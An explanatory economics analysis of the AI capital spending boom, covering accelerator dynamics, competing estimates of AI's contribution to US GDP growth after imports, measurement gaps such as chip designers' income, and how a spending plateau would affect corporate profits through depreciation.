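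The calculation uses the $620 billion starting stock and total spending of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Call the productivity multiple *m*. In the first year, companies replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it to *m* times its size. In the next three years they replace a quarter of the new stock each year. Total spending is then:

620 × (0.25 + *m* − 1 + 0.75*m*) = 2,452

This gives *m* = 2.7, meaning the AI sector would have to become 2.7 times as productive for the companies to break even at the assumed 15% return. The result depends partly on the estimate of 2027 spending, for which no company had given formal guidance. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, *m* would be about 2.4.

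In the model, the sector produced about 3% of output before the boom, so multiplying that output by 2.7 adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8% a year. This is far more than Acemoglu's estimate, but it includes the effect of the extra equipment as well as the gain in productivity. A second jump of the same size would raise the total gain in GDP to 20%, and a third would raise it to 58%.

The 2.7 measures what companies appear to believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers can be wrong together, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also be investing to win a market that can't support all of them. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required multiple still ranged from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending, but shared optimism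 still could. Companies could also be investing less than the technology justifies, if their managers are cautious or they are protecting a monopoly.

### The accelerator

Even if the companies are right about AI, their spending may not last. In the same model, companies in 2028 see a 50% chance of another jump in productivity and spend $1,715 billion to raise their stock from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. If the jump doesn't come, spending falls to $741 billion in 2029, enough to replace a quarter of the stock. Productivity hasn't fallen and the stock is at a record, but companies have stopped expanding it. The drop is this sudden only because companies in this version can adjust their stock within a year. In a second version, they close a third of the gap between their actual and desired stock each year, which spreads out the change.

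Investment depends on how fast demand is growing, because companies need extra equipment only when they have to produce more. Economists call this the accelerator. The idea goes back to Thomas Nixon Carver in 1903 and Albert Aftalion in 1909, according to HET Website's *The Aftalion-Clark Accelerator*. The best-known early statement is Clark's *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (1917).

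*Statistical Evidence on the Acceleration Principle* (Tinbergen, 1938) gives an example. Shoe factories produce 100 a year with machines worth 500, and replace a tenth of the machines each year, so machine makers sell 50. If demand for shoes rises by 10%, the factories need 10% more machines, which adds another 50 and doubles machine sales. If demand for shoes then stays at its new level, machine sales fall back to 55.

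The next table applies the same reasoning to computing. The required stock is the amount needed to meet customers' demand, and companies replace 20% of the opening stock each year.

| Year | Required stock | Growth in demand | Expansion | Replacement | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | | |
| 2 | 200 | 100% | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 300 | 50% | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 4 | 350 | 17% | 50 | 60 | 110 |

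In year 4, demand grows by 17% and investment falls by 21%. Investment would have stayed at 140 only if demand had grown by 27%, raising the required stock to 380, as in the first row of the earlier table on flat spending. Companies that keep their equipment fully used can spend 140 every year only if demand grows by 27%, then 17%, then 12%.

For the hyperscalers to hold spending at $1,090 billion after 2027, demand for their stock of data centres would have to grow by about 25% in 2028 and 15% in 2029. If demand grew by only 10% in 2028, they would need about $757 billion of investment that year, 31% less than in 2027. If growth in demand slows sharply, spending is therefore more likely to fall than to level off.

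Suppliers one stage further back face larger swings in orders. Suppose all the investment in the table is spent on chips, and chip makers need one dollar of factory equipment for every dollar of yearly chip sales. A tenth of that equipment wears out each year. To raise output from 120 to 140 in year 3, chip makers buy 32 of equipment, 20 to expand and 12 to replace what has worn out. In year 4 they need capacity for only 110. They still have enough for 126 after wear, so they buy no equipment, even though demand for computing has risen by 17%. In practice, equipment makers such as ASML and Applied Materials would not lose all their orders, because chip makers also produce for phones, cars and ordinary computers.

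In 1939, Paul Samuelson combined the accelerator with the multiplier. Suppose a government starts spending $1 billion in every period, households spend half of the previous period's income, and companies invest $1 for every $1 increase in consumption. National income goes from $1 billion to $2 billion and then $2.5 billion. Consumption then grows more slowly, so investment drops, which lowers income and slows consumption further. Income falls to $1.875 billion before it settles at $2 billion. If companies invested more than $2 for every $1 increase in consumption, the swings in income would grow instead of fading.

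The link from national income back to AI investment is probably weaker than in Samuelson's model. Hyperscalers are building for growth in AI use, which has been far faster than growth in household spending. A fall in AI investment would lower incomes among builders and suppliers, but they buy only a small part of the world's computing. Feedback is likely to be stronger within the AI industry, where labs rent computers with money from investors. If a slowdown made those investors cautious, the labs would rent less and the hyperscalers would need fewer machines.

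### What weakens or strengthens the accelerator

Historical evidence supports only a weak form of the accelerator. Tinbergen tested it using industry data from before the First World War. In Britain, France and Germany, a 10% change in railway traffic went with a change of about 5% in the stock of locomotives and wagons, compared with the 10% that an exact accelerator would imply. The two moved closely together only in Germany. He found no useful relationship for cotton spinning or shipping. Profits explained investment in spinning better than growth in demand did.

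Tinbergen saw two reasons why the simple version fails. Companies with spare capacity can meet higher demand without buying anything, and companies can't shrink their stock of equipment faster than it wears out. The first reason has applied less to AI, because data centres have been running close to full capacity. If a plateau left machines idle, that reason would apply more, and demand could recover for some time before investment did. Tinbergen also assumed that production methods don't change suddenly, which is a poor description of AI.

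Order backlogs can delay the effect. *Unfilled Orders, Delivery Periods, and Price Changes*, a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how producers can let a backlog grow when orders rise and work it off when they fall. Suppose data centre owners order 120, 140 and 110 of equipment, as in the table, but suppliers can deliver only 120 a year. Suppliers deliver 120 in all three years, and their backlog is zero, then 20, then 10. Orders fall by 21% in the third year, but production doesn't change. A fall in orders could therefore take a year or more to reach GDP.

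Long waits for delivery can also make orders swing more. *Causes and Implications of Changes in Unfilled Orders and Inventories* presents models in which orders vary more relative to sales when delivery is delayed. A company that has to wait a year for servers must order for next year's growth as well as this year's, so if it expects growth to slow, it cuts its orders by more than it would without the wait. In November 1999, Intel was short of Pentium III processors and planned a new factory. About a year later, it warned that revenue would be below forecast and blamed cancelled orders and a slowing economy.

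Fast obsolescence makes investment steadier because replacement makes up more of it. The next table applies three rates of wear to the same required stock of 100, 200, 300 and 350.

| Yearly wear | Investment in year 3 | Investment in year 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 | 65 | −41% |
| 20% | 140 | 110 | −21% |
| 40% | 180 | 170 | −6% |

Chips and servers are near the middle of this range, while buildings and power equipment are closer to the top row, so construction should fall by more than server purchases when demand slows. A company replacing old servers can put the new ones in the same building. Since construction is mostly domestic and servers are mostly imported, American output could fall by more than one would expect from the drop in total spending.

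Companies can postpone replacement, however. Carpinelli and colleagues note that owners can move older GPUs to less demanding work when newer ones arrive. In a downturn, owners could keep them running for another year or two, so spending could temporarily fall below the replacement level. If servers last five years, the large purchases of 2026 and 2027 will need replacing around 2031 and 2032, which could raise spending again long after demand has slowed.

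More efficient models can deepen a fall in investment. Suppose that in year 4 of the accelerator example, with 20% wear, better software cuts the computing needed for each answer by 20%. The required stock is then 280 instead of 350. Companies already have 300, so they replace only 40 of the 60 that wears out. Investment falls from 140 to 40, instead of to 110, even though customers are asking for 17% more answers. Better chips have a similar but smaller effect. With the original software, if a dollar bought 25% more computing, companies could buy the 110 they need for 88.

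Lower costs can also increase demand. In the software example, the required stock would return to 350 if lower costs led customers to use 25% more. So far, demand has grown much faster than efficiency gains have reduced the need for equipment, or spending would not have risen as it has. Carpinelli and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that when demand grows by about 1,000% a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, the next year's growth is nearly impossible to forecast. If a company ordered equipment for another year of such growth and demand only doubled, it would own more than five times as much as it needed.

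## How much AI spending adds to US GDP growth

Published estimates of AI's direct contribution to US growth range from about zero to 1.3 percentage points. Much of the gap comes from how economists treat imports. The forecasting firm Capital Economics points out that American companies now import nearly all their computer hardware, which they did not do during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

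### Why statisticians subtract imports

When calculating GDP, statisticians subtract imports only to remove foreign production already counted in investment and the other components, so buying a foreign server doesn't reduce GDP.

Suppose a cloud company pays $3 million for a rack of GPUs, roughly the price in an example from Carpinelli and her co-authors. The rack costs $2.9 million at the border, and American firms earn the other $100,000 for trucking and installing it. Investment rises by $3 million and imports by $2.9 million, so GDP rises by $100,000.

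The company also spends $1 million on a building to house the rack. American builders, electricians and materials account for $900,000 of that and imported switchgear for the other $100,000, so GDP rises by $900,000. The building costs a third as much as the rack but adds nine times as much to GDP. Imports make up 75% of the whole $4 million project, the same share that Furman assumes for the recent rise in data centre spending.

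Data centre construction is a small part of the boom. In July 2025, companies were spending about $41 billion a year to build data centres, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The increase over the previous year added roughly 0.1% to GDP.

GDP calculations subtract imports of AI equipment, but they also count the same equipment in investment or inventories, which adds about as much back. GDP would therefore be about the same if companies had not bought it. People often misread the subtraction as a loss of growth. In November 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter, a figure calculated by analysts at a firm called Euler, and concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back.

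### The main estimates

Carpinelli and colleagues start with all private investment in information processing equipment and software, then subtract technology imports. Subtracting imports reduces the contribution to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. They say the net contribution averaged around 20% of growth over the first three quarters, although their quarterly figures imply about 15%. Consumer spending added more to growth in every quarter.

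In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Patro and Rubinton (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, counted spending on software, information processing equipment, research and development, and data centres, without subtracting imports. *AI Added 'Basically Zero' To US Economic Growth Last Year* reports that this spending accounted for 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025, but the economists' own summary applies the figure to the first nine months. The longer period is more plausible because it implies a contribution of about one percentage point, in line with other estimates that do not subtract imports. For the third quarter alone, 39% would mean 1.7 points, even though technology investment grew far more slowly that quarter than in the previous two.

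The Federal Reserve note by Soto and colleagues adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios (2026) published the results for two quarters. Imports offset most of the contribution to GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 and less than half of it in the first quarter of 2026.

Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, attributed 0.3 percentage points of growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). For the first quarter of 2026, the firm's Oliver Allen estimated that AI accounted for about half of growth, even after subtracting imports, according to Platypus Economics. That would be about one percentage point, compared with 0.73 in the Federal Reserve note.

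Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending raised GDP by 0.4 points in 2025 "through various channels" and forecasts a similar amount in 2026. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* also estimates 0.4 points for 2025. Its estimate includes data centre buildings, their non-computing equipment and the AI services that the national accounts treat as investment.

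Goldman Sachs's estimates have consistently been near the bottom of the range. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, called AI's contribution in 2025 "basically zero", according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026 the bank at first expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the official figures, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). In November it forecast 0.2 points for both 2026 and 2027. At the other end of the range, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo says AI investment added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

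| Estimate | Period | Contribution (points) | Before subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025 Q1 | 0.3 | above 1 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025 Q2 | 0.6 | n/a |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025 Q3 | 0.2 | n/a |
| Patro and Rubinton | 2025 Q1–Q3 | n/a | about 1 |
| Pantheon | 2025 Q1–Q3 | 0.3 | n/a |
| Soto and colleagues | 2025 Q4 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Soto and colleagues | 2026 Q1 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
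| Oxford Economics | 2025 | 0.4 | n/a |
| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 | n/a |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | about 0 | n/a |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 and 2027 | 0.2 each year | n/a |

Estimates of AI spending's contribution to GDP growth are mostly between zero and 0.6 percentage points if they subtract imports, and around one point or more if they don't. Quarterly figures vary more than annual ones, so 0.73 points for early 2026 is compatible with Goldman's estimate of 0.2 for the whole year.

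### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how much AI spending adds to GDP growth depend heavily on whether they include software. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, software accounted for almost three quarters of technology's contribution to growth in private investment in the second quarter of 2025. American firms write much of their own software, so most of this spending remains after imports are subtracted. Most spending on computing equipment is offset by imports. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) shows that investment in computers and net imports of computers have risen almost in step, both to around $400 billion a year. Counting only computers therefore gives a result near zero, and adding software makes it clearly positive. But the software category also includes payroll systems and video games, and nobody knows exactly how much of its growth is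 due to AI.

Subtracting a baseline can remove some of the ordinary spending. If computers and software added 0.5 points to growth in a typical year before the boom and now add 1.2, AI accounts for 0.7 points. The baseline must be a growth trend, because subtracting a fixed amount, such as what companies spent in 2022, lowers the level of AI spending but doesn't change its yearly increase or its contribution to growth. Soto and colleagues warn that baselines also become less reliable over time because other trends change.

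Matching imports to investment is also difficult. Some imported computers are laptops for households, which don't count as investment. Soto and colleagues therefore multiply trade in computers by capital goods' share of total trade in capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60%, they would subtract 60 cents for each dollar of computer imports. They probably subtract too little, since much of the recent increase in these imports consists of servers, which are capital goods. With a share of 60%, removing the adjustment would raise the import drag in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.45 to 0.75 points and cut AI's net contribution from 0.73 to 0.43.

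Other methods can subtract too much for imports. Some GPUs arrive in the United States from Asia, go to Mexico for assembly and come back inside finished servers. Suppose $2 million of chips make that trip and return in a rack worth $2.9 million. Imports rise by $4.9 million and exports by $2 million, so net imports rise by $2.9 million. An economist who subtracts all the imports but ignores the exports subtracts $2 million too much. Epoch AI finds that US computer exports have grown from around $50 billion a year in 2023 to more than $150 billion, mostly through such re-exports.

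Comparing investment with imports while ignoring inventories creates timing errors. If the rack arrives in September and stays in a warehouse until January, imports and inventories both rise by $2.9 million in the third quarter. In the first quarter of the next year, investment rises by $2.9 million and inventories fall by the same amount. The rack adds nothing to GDP in either quarter, but an economist who ignores inventories will record a $2.9 million loss in the third quarter and a $2.9 million gain in the first.

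Tariffs make this more common. Goldman's economists suspected that companies had rushed to import AI equipment in early 2025 before tariffs rose (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*). Kommersant gives a similar reason for the surge in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due on 4 December. The problem affects annual estimates less, because most equipment goes into use within a year of arriving.

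### The third quarter of 2026

In the latest BEA figures, final sales to private domestic purchasers, which combine consumer spending and private fixed investment, grew at an annual rate of 5.8%, compared with 4.3% for GDP. The higher figure includes spending on imported servers, so it overstates growth in American production, though commentators often treat it as the economy's underlying strength. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that, in the first estimate for the quarter, business investment grew 12.7% and software investment 9.6%.

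In Chinn's calculation on Econbrowser, AI investment and AI imports roughly cancel out, so nearly all the growth came from the rest of the economy. AI probably contributed somewhat more than this, because his investment figure covers only computers and software, not data centre buildings or power stations, and his import figure includes chips that companies later re-exported. Some of the imports may also have gone into inventories. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton found that inventories were the main difference from the previous quarter in the first estimate.

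Brown attributes the upward revision of third-quarter growth partly to AI investment. But BEA also raised its figures for AI-related imports, so AI explains less of the revision than the investment figures alone suggest.

### The claim that AI produced nearly all growth in early 2025

In 2025, Furman wrote on X that 92% of US growth between January and June had come from investment in software and information processing equipment. Newspapers turned this into a claim about AI companies. In the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. economy was stagnant but for AI* (Wilner, 2025) attributed the 92% to AI infrastructure built by California's technology giants.

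The calculation counted all business spending on software and computers, whether or not it was related to AI. It also didn't subtract imports, and imports of computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter of 2025.

The official growth figures at the time were −0.6% and 3.8% for the two quarters, an average of 1.6%, so a 92% share meant about 1.5 percentage points. After subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues put the average contribution at 0.45 points, or 28% of growth. The investment bank Evercore ISI reached a similar result, and put the share at 70% before subtracting imports. The difference between 92% and 70% shows that the estimates depended heavily on the method even before adjusting for imports.

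If the contributions are unchanged, the revised growth figures of 0.1% and 4% would lower the 92% share to a little over 70% and the 28% share to 22%.

Shares of growth are misleading when some parts of the economy are shrinking. Consumer spending added an average of 1.05 points in the same two quarters, which was 66% of growth. Added to Furman's 92%, that makes 158%. The total exceeds 100% because other components fell. The problem is worse when growth is close to zero. In the last quarter of 2025, Soto and colleagues found a net contribution of only 0.14 points, but this was 70% of the 0.2% growth now on record.

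AI spending's share of growth also doesn't show what would have happened without AI. By mid-2026 Platypus Economics attributed more than three fifths of growth over five quarters to AI-related spending, before subtracting imports. It added that without the boom, workers and capital would have gone elsewhere, and interest rates might have been lower.

Economists disagree about how much other activity AI spending has displaced. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI borrowing has raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced their investment by perhaps $10 billion, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). Dean Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, sees more displacement, mainly through competition for construction workers and chips. The more activity AI spending has displaced, the less GDP growth would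 have fallen without it.

### What the official figures may miss

Misclassifying an import can lower measured GDP. If statisticians record the $3 million rack as an everyday business input, they subtract the $2.9 million import but don't add the rack to investment. Measured GDP then falls by $2.9 million, even though production hasn't fallen. Morningstar thinks that BEA undercounts investment in computing equipment and that a full count would have raised AI's contribution to GDP growth in 2025 from 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

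Prices are another source of error. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades, according to Baker. If spending on computers rises 20% and prices rise 13%, real investment grows only about 6%. When a new chip costs more because it does more, statisticians should count part of the increase as extra quantity, but that part is hard to estimate for products that change every year. For imported equipment, a mistake has little effect on GDP as long as statisticians make the same one in both investment and imports.

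A larger omission may be the income of American chip designers. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, Nvidia pays contractors in Asia $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker builds it into a machine and sells the machine to an American data centre for $50,000. The American accounts record $50,000 of investment and $50,000 of imports, so GDP doesn't change. Yet Nvidia has added $30,000 through design work in the United States. That $30,000 should be recorded as an export, but it isn't, because the chip never left an American port and no foreign company paid for a licence.

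This problem mostly doesn't affect Apple's income. When Apple imports an iPhone and sells it to an American, the import is valued at only what Apple paid the factory, so Apple's markup counts towards GDP. When Apple sells abroad, its foreign subsidiaries usually send the markup home as a payment for intellectual property.

Epoch AI estimates the missing amount from Nvidia's American operating income, and concludes that reported annual GDP growth has recently been about 0.3 percentage points too low. International guidelines call for counting such sales as exports. BEA told Epoch AI that it lacks the data to do so, since customs forms do not cover goods that never cross the US border. An earlier proposal to make the change also met objections that it would count foreign manufacturing as American.

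Gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the economy by adding up incomes, does include Nvidia's profits and wages. If Epoch AI is right and nothing else changes, GDI should therefore grow faster than GDP. It grew 0.1 points faster in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This is weak evidence for Epoch AI's view, because GDI has larger errors of its own, including income that people hide from the tax authorities.

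Goldman Sachs found a similar gap using a different method. Its economists started with the revenue of AI infrastructure companies and removed price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad. Lichtenberg reported that this gave a "true" gain of $160 billion between 2022 and 2025, compared with $45 billion in the official figures. That is 0.3 points of annual growth instead of 0.1. The two corrections overlap, so adding Epoch AI's 0.3 points to Goldman's "true" figure would count some income twice.

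Epoch AI also calculates that the understatement of GDP growth could approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially. If its income levelled off instead, official GDP would still be too low, but official GDP growth would be about right. Growth would then have slowed by about 0.3 points more than the official figures showed.

A broader complaint is that GDP misses the growth in what AI systems produce. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Most of that growth came from better algorithms, which let the same machines do more. The estimate is useful for judging technical progress but of little use for predicting how much GDP growth would slow if capital spending levelled off, which depends on how much companies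 pay American producers.

### Who bears the loss when spending falls

Imports reduce the loss from a fall in spending as much as they reduce the gain from a rise. Cancelling the $4 million project above would lower US GDP by $1 million and production abroad by $3 million. With the same import share, a $100 billion fall in AI spending inside the United States would directly reduce US GDP by $25 billion, or 0.08%. The loss would be smaller if companies cancelled only the racks and finished the buildings.

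Americans could lose more income than this suggests, because the price of an imported server includes the American chip designer's earnings. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia keeps $30,000 of each $50,000 import. If that held for all $75 billion of cancelled imports, American chip designers would lose $45 billion that official GDP excludes. The actual proportion is probably lower, since servers also contain memory and other parts, but the loss would still reduce corporate profits and share prices.

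Much of the remaining loss would fall on Asia. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, reported by Axios. Customs records do not show clearly who earns the money. Carpinelli and colleagues found that servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam, but much of the work there is assembly. The most valuable foreign parts are processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

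Taiwan's national accounts include what Nvidia pays TSMC and other Taiwanese firms, but not Nvidia's markup. Even so, Taiwan is far more exposed than the United States relative to the size of its economy. If Taiwanese firms lost $30 billion of production, the loss would be about 3% of Taiwan's GDP, which is roughly $1 trillion, compared with 0.1% of American GDP.

South Korea is exposed to a slowdown in AI spending mostly through memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI servers, according to Soto and colleagues. Memory prices have risen because supply is short, so a slowdown could lower both prices and volumes. If Korean firms sold 10% less memory at 20% lower prices, their memory revenue would fall by 28%.

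Chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea order factory equipment well before they can deliver more chips. Goldman Sachs therefore uses both places' imports of chip-making machinery as an early indicator of American AI spending.

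## How capital spending becomes profit, and what a plateau does to earnings

AI spending raises suppliers' profits at once but buyers' costs only gradually. When a cloud company buys a server, the supplier records the whole sale as revenue, while the buyer spreads the cost over the server's expected life as a yearly expense called depreciation. While spending climbs, suppliers' sales far exceed buyers' depreciation. After spending levels off, depreciation keeps rising toward the level of sales, so total profits can fall even though companies are buying as much as before.

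### One purchase in two sets of accounts

Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, give the example of an AI chip that costs $50,000 and lasts five years, so its owner records an expense of $10,000 a year. They put Nvidia's gross margin on data centre chips, the share of revenue left after production costs, at roughly 75%. At that margin, Nvidia would spend about $12,500 making the chip and record a gross profit of about $37,500 at the time of sale. Before counting any revenue the chip earns, the sale raises the two companies' combined profit by about $27,500 in the first year and lowers it by $10,000 in each of the next four.

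If the owner buys one such chip every year, Nvidia earns $37,500 each time, but the owner's depreciation rises by $10,000 a year until it reaches $50,000 in the fifth year. Excluding any revenue from the chips, the two companies' combined profit falls from $27,500 in the first year to a loss of $12,500 in the fifth, although Nvidia's sales have not changed.

### The Kalecki-Levy equation

The same reasoning applies to all companies together. Jerome Levy, an American businessman, worked it out before the First World War, and the Polish economist Michał Kalecki reached it independently in the 1930s.

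The simplest case is an economy with no government or foreign trade, in which workers spend all their wages and companies pay no dividends. Companies receive money from consumers and from other companies that buy equipment. Their costs are wages and depreciation. (Everyday purchases between companies cancel out, because one company's revenue is another's cost in the same year.) Consumption equals wages, so those two cancel as well:

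profits = investment − depreciation

If wages are $1,000, equipment purchases $300 and depreciation $200, companies take in $1,300, record $1,200 in expenses and make a profit of $100. If they buy another $100 of equipment, profits rise to $200, less the first year's depreciation on the new machines. This is true even if the equipment maker pays most of the extra $100 to its workers, because the workers spend it at other companies.

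Investment minus depreciation is net investment. Adding dividends, saving, government and trade gives the full equation for profits after tax:

profits = net investment + dividends − household saving − government saving − foreign saving

A government deficit is negative saving, so it raises profits. Foreign saving is what foreigners earn from the country minus what they spend there.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't show what causes what. An extra $100 billion of AI spending raises profits by $100 billion, before depreciation, only if nothing else on the right-hand side changes. If companies pay for it by cancelling $100 billion of other investment, total profits don't change. If $75 billion of it goes to imports and foreigners don't spend any more in the United States, American profits rise by only $25 billion.

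A plateau in AI spending could hurt the earnings of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, more than its small direct effect on GDP would suggest. These companies report worldwide profits, so Nvidia's profit on a server assembled in Mexico counts in full, even where it isn't part of GDP.

### Depreciation on a path that levels off

The next table uses the same spending path as the earlier worked example, except that spending stays at $1,400 billion from year 4 on. Companies write off each purchase in five equal annual parts, starting in the year they buy it. Each year's depreciation is therefore a fifth of total spending over that year and the previous four.

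| Year | Spending ($bn) | Depreciation ($bn) | Gap ($bn) | Change in gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 320 | |
| 2 | 800 | 240 | 560 | +240 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 480 | 720 | +160 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 760 | 640 | −80 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 1,040 | 360 | −280 |
| 6 | 1,400 | 1,240 | 160 | −200 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 1,360 | 40 | −120 |
| 8 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 | −40 |

Capital spending raises total profits by the amount it exceeds depreciation. This boost peaks at $720 billion in year 3, a year before spending peaks, because in year 4 spending rises by $200 billion but depreciation rises by $280 billion. The boost falls to zero in year 8.

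The plateau therefore reduces profits for longer than it reduces GDP growth. AI spending stops contributing to GDP growth in year 5, and its contribution stays at zero while spending is flat. The boost to profits shrinks by $280 billion in the same year, the largest drop on the path, and keeps shrinking for three more years. If companies also cut spending by 10% in year 6, the boost that year would be $48 billion instead of $160 billion.

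The example leaves out revenue from AI services, which could offset some or all of the decline. It also leaves out equipment bought before year 1. Depreciation on that equipment lowers profits at the start but disappears as companies finish writing it off, which would make the later fall in profits smaller. All the suppliers in the example are American, but TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix actually earn a good part of the money, and their shareholders, rather than those of S&P 500 companies, would bear that part of the loss.

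Applying the five-year rule to Vanguard's series for the hyperscalers, including purchases since 2020, gives a rough idea of where the real boom stands.

| Year | Spending ($bn) | Estimated depreciation ($bn) | Gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 241 | 156 | 85 |
| 2025 | 416 | 220 | 196 |
| 2026 | 777 | 349 | 428 |
| 2027 | 1,100 | 538 | 562 |
| 2028 | 1,200 | 747 | 453 |
| 2029 | 1,100 | 919 | 181 |
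| 2030 | 1,200 | 1,075 | 125 |

On these forecasts, the gap peaks in 2027, then narrows by about $110 billion in 2028 and $270 billion in 2029. Five years is too short a life for buildings. If 35% of the money goes on buildings that last 20 years, the gap is wider every year but still peaks in 2027.

Faster growth in spending would delay the peak. In Goldman's forecast of 3 December, global spending on AI infrastructure rises by $670 billion in 2028, to $2.01 trillion. Depreciation could rise by at most a fifth of that year's spending, or $402 billion, so the gap between spending and depreciation would still be widening. As with GDP, this depends on data centres that builders have not started.

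The ratio of capital spending to depreciation is already higher than at the peaks of earlier investment cycles, including the dot-com boom, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). In the past cycles it describes, companies overshot and then invested less for a time, so flat spending would be a milder ending.

### AI's share of earnings growth

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment accounts for about half of the growth in S&P 500 earnings per share (EPS) in 2026. For an index, EPS is the combined profit of its companies, scaled to one unit of the index. The estimate has risen with forecasts of capital spending. Earlier in the year, when analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend $670 billion, Goldman Sachs put the share at about 40%. By late May, analysts expected $754 billion, and Goldman Sachs put the share at roughly half (*The S&P 500 Is Forecast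 to Climb*, 2026).

The May estimate counts the earnings growth of companies that benefit from AI spending. Most of it comes from chip makers, along with some makers of other hardware, industrial companies and utilities. The estimate measures how much these companies contribute to the index, not how much AI adds to total profits. Their growth includes some business unrelated to AI, and their profits don't subtract the depreciation that hyperscalers record on the same equipment. But the estimate also omits the profits of companies outside the group that sell to construction workers or chip engineers.

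Other published estimates of shares of earnings growth cover different groups of companies. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) attributes about half of earnings growth in the second quarter of 2026 to AI infrastructure companies, including the hyperscalers. In December 2025 Goldman expected the seven largest companies to contribute 46% of earnings growth in 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Goldman Sachs forecasts S&P 500 EPS growth of +12% Y/Y in 2026*. That group includes Apple, which sells mainly to consumers, and excludes the memory maker Micron. Parameter, a less established site, reports a Goldman analysis that names Nvidia and Micron as the main drivers of the index's earnings growth.

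Upgrades to profit forecasts have come from a similarly narrow set of companies. At one point in 2026, analysts had raised their estimates of 2027 index earnings by 8% since January. Excluding AI infrastructure and energy companies, the estimates had not risen, according to Asianet Newsable.

Analysts expect profits at the companies that benefit from AI spending to grow 106% in 2026, 54% in 2027 and 26% in 2028, according to a December Goldman note cited in 东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点？* (2026). For every $100 these companies earned in 2025, annual profits would rise by $106 in 2026, $111 in 2027 and $82 in 2028. The growth rate nearly halves in 2027, but the dollar increase doesn't shrink until 2028.

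### Goldman's forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Goldman raised its earnings forecasts repeatedly in 2026. Bloomberg's *Goldman’s Snider Sees S&P 500 Profits Jumping 12% on AI, Economy* (2025) and Newsquawk reported the first forecast in the table, and Goldman published the second itself. The September forecast comes from 东方财富网's *高盛：AI投资热贡献美股近半数盈利增长 但明年这一动力将逐渐消失* (2026), and the November forecast comes from EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026).

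| Date published or reported | 2026 EPS | 2027 EPS | 2028 EPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | $305 (+12%) | $336 (+10%) | n/a |
| 28 May 2026 | $340 (+24%) | $385 (+13%) | n/a |
| 21 September 2026 | n/a | $415 (+11%) | $460 (+11%) |
| 14 November 2026 | +36% | +11% | n/a |
| 7 December 2026 | about +30% | +18% | $460 (+11%) |

The increase in forecast EPS growth for 2027 from 11% to 18% probably doesn't reflect higher expected earnings that year. EPS of $460 in 2028, after growth of 11%, implies about $414 for 2027, almost exactly the September forecast of $415. The growth rate rose because the 2026 starting point fell. Growth of 11% to $415 implies 2026 EPS of about $374, while growth of 18% implies about $352. The December growth rates exclude accounting gains on stakes that large technology companies hold in other firms, and those gains would explain the difference of roughly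 $20.

In the December note, Goldman forecasts that earnings growth will slow to 11% in 2028 as AI investment contributes less and chip makers' margins narrow. Its forecast of $460 is about 8% below the analyst consensus of $499. That gap is typical, since over the past 35 years earnings have tended to come in 5–10% below what analysts expected two years earlier.

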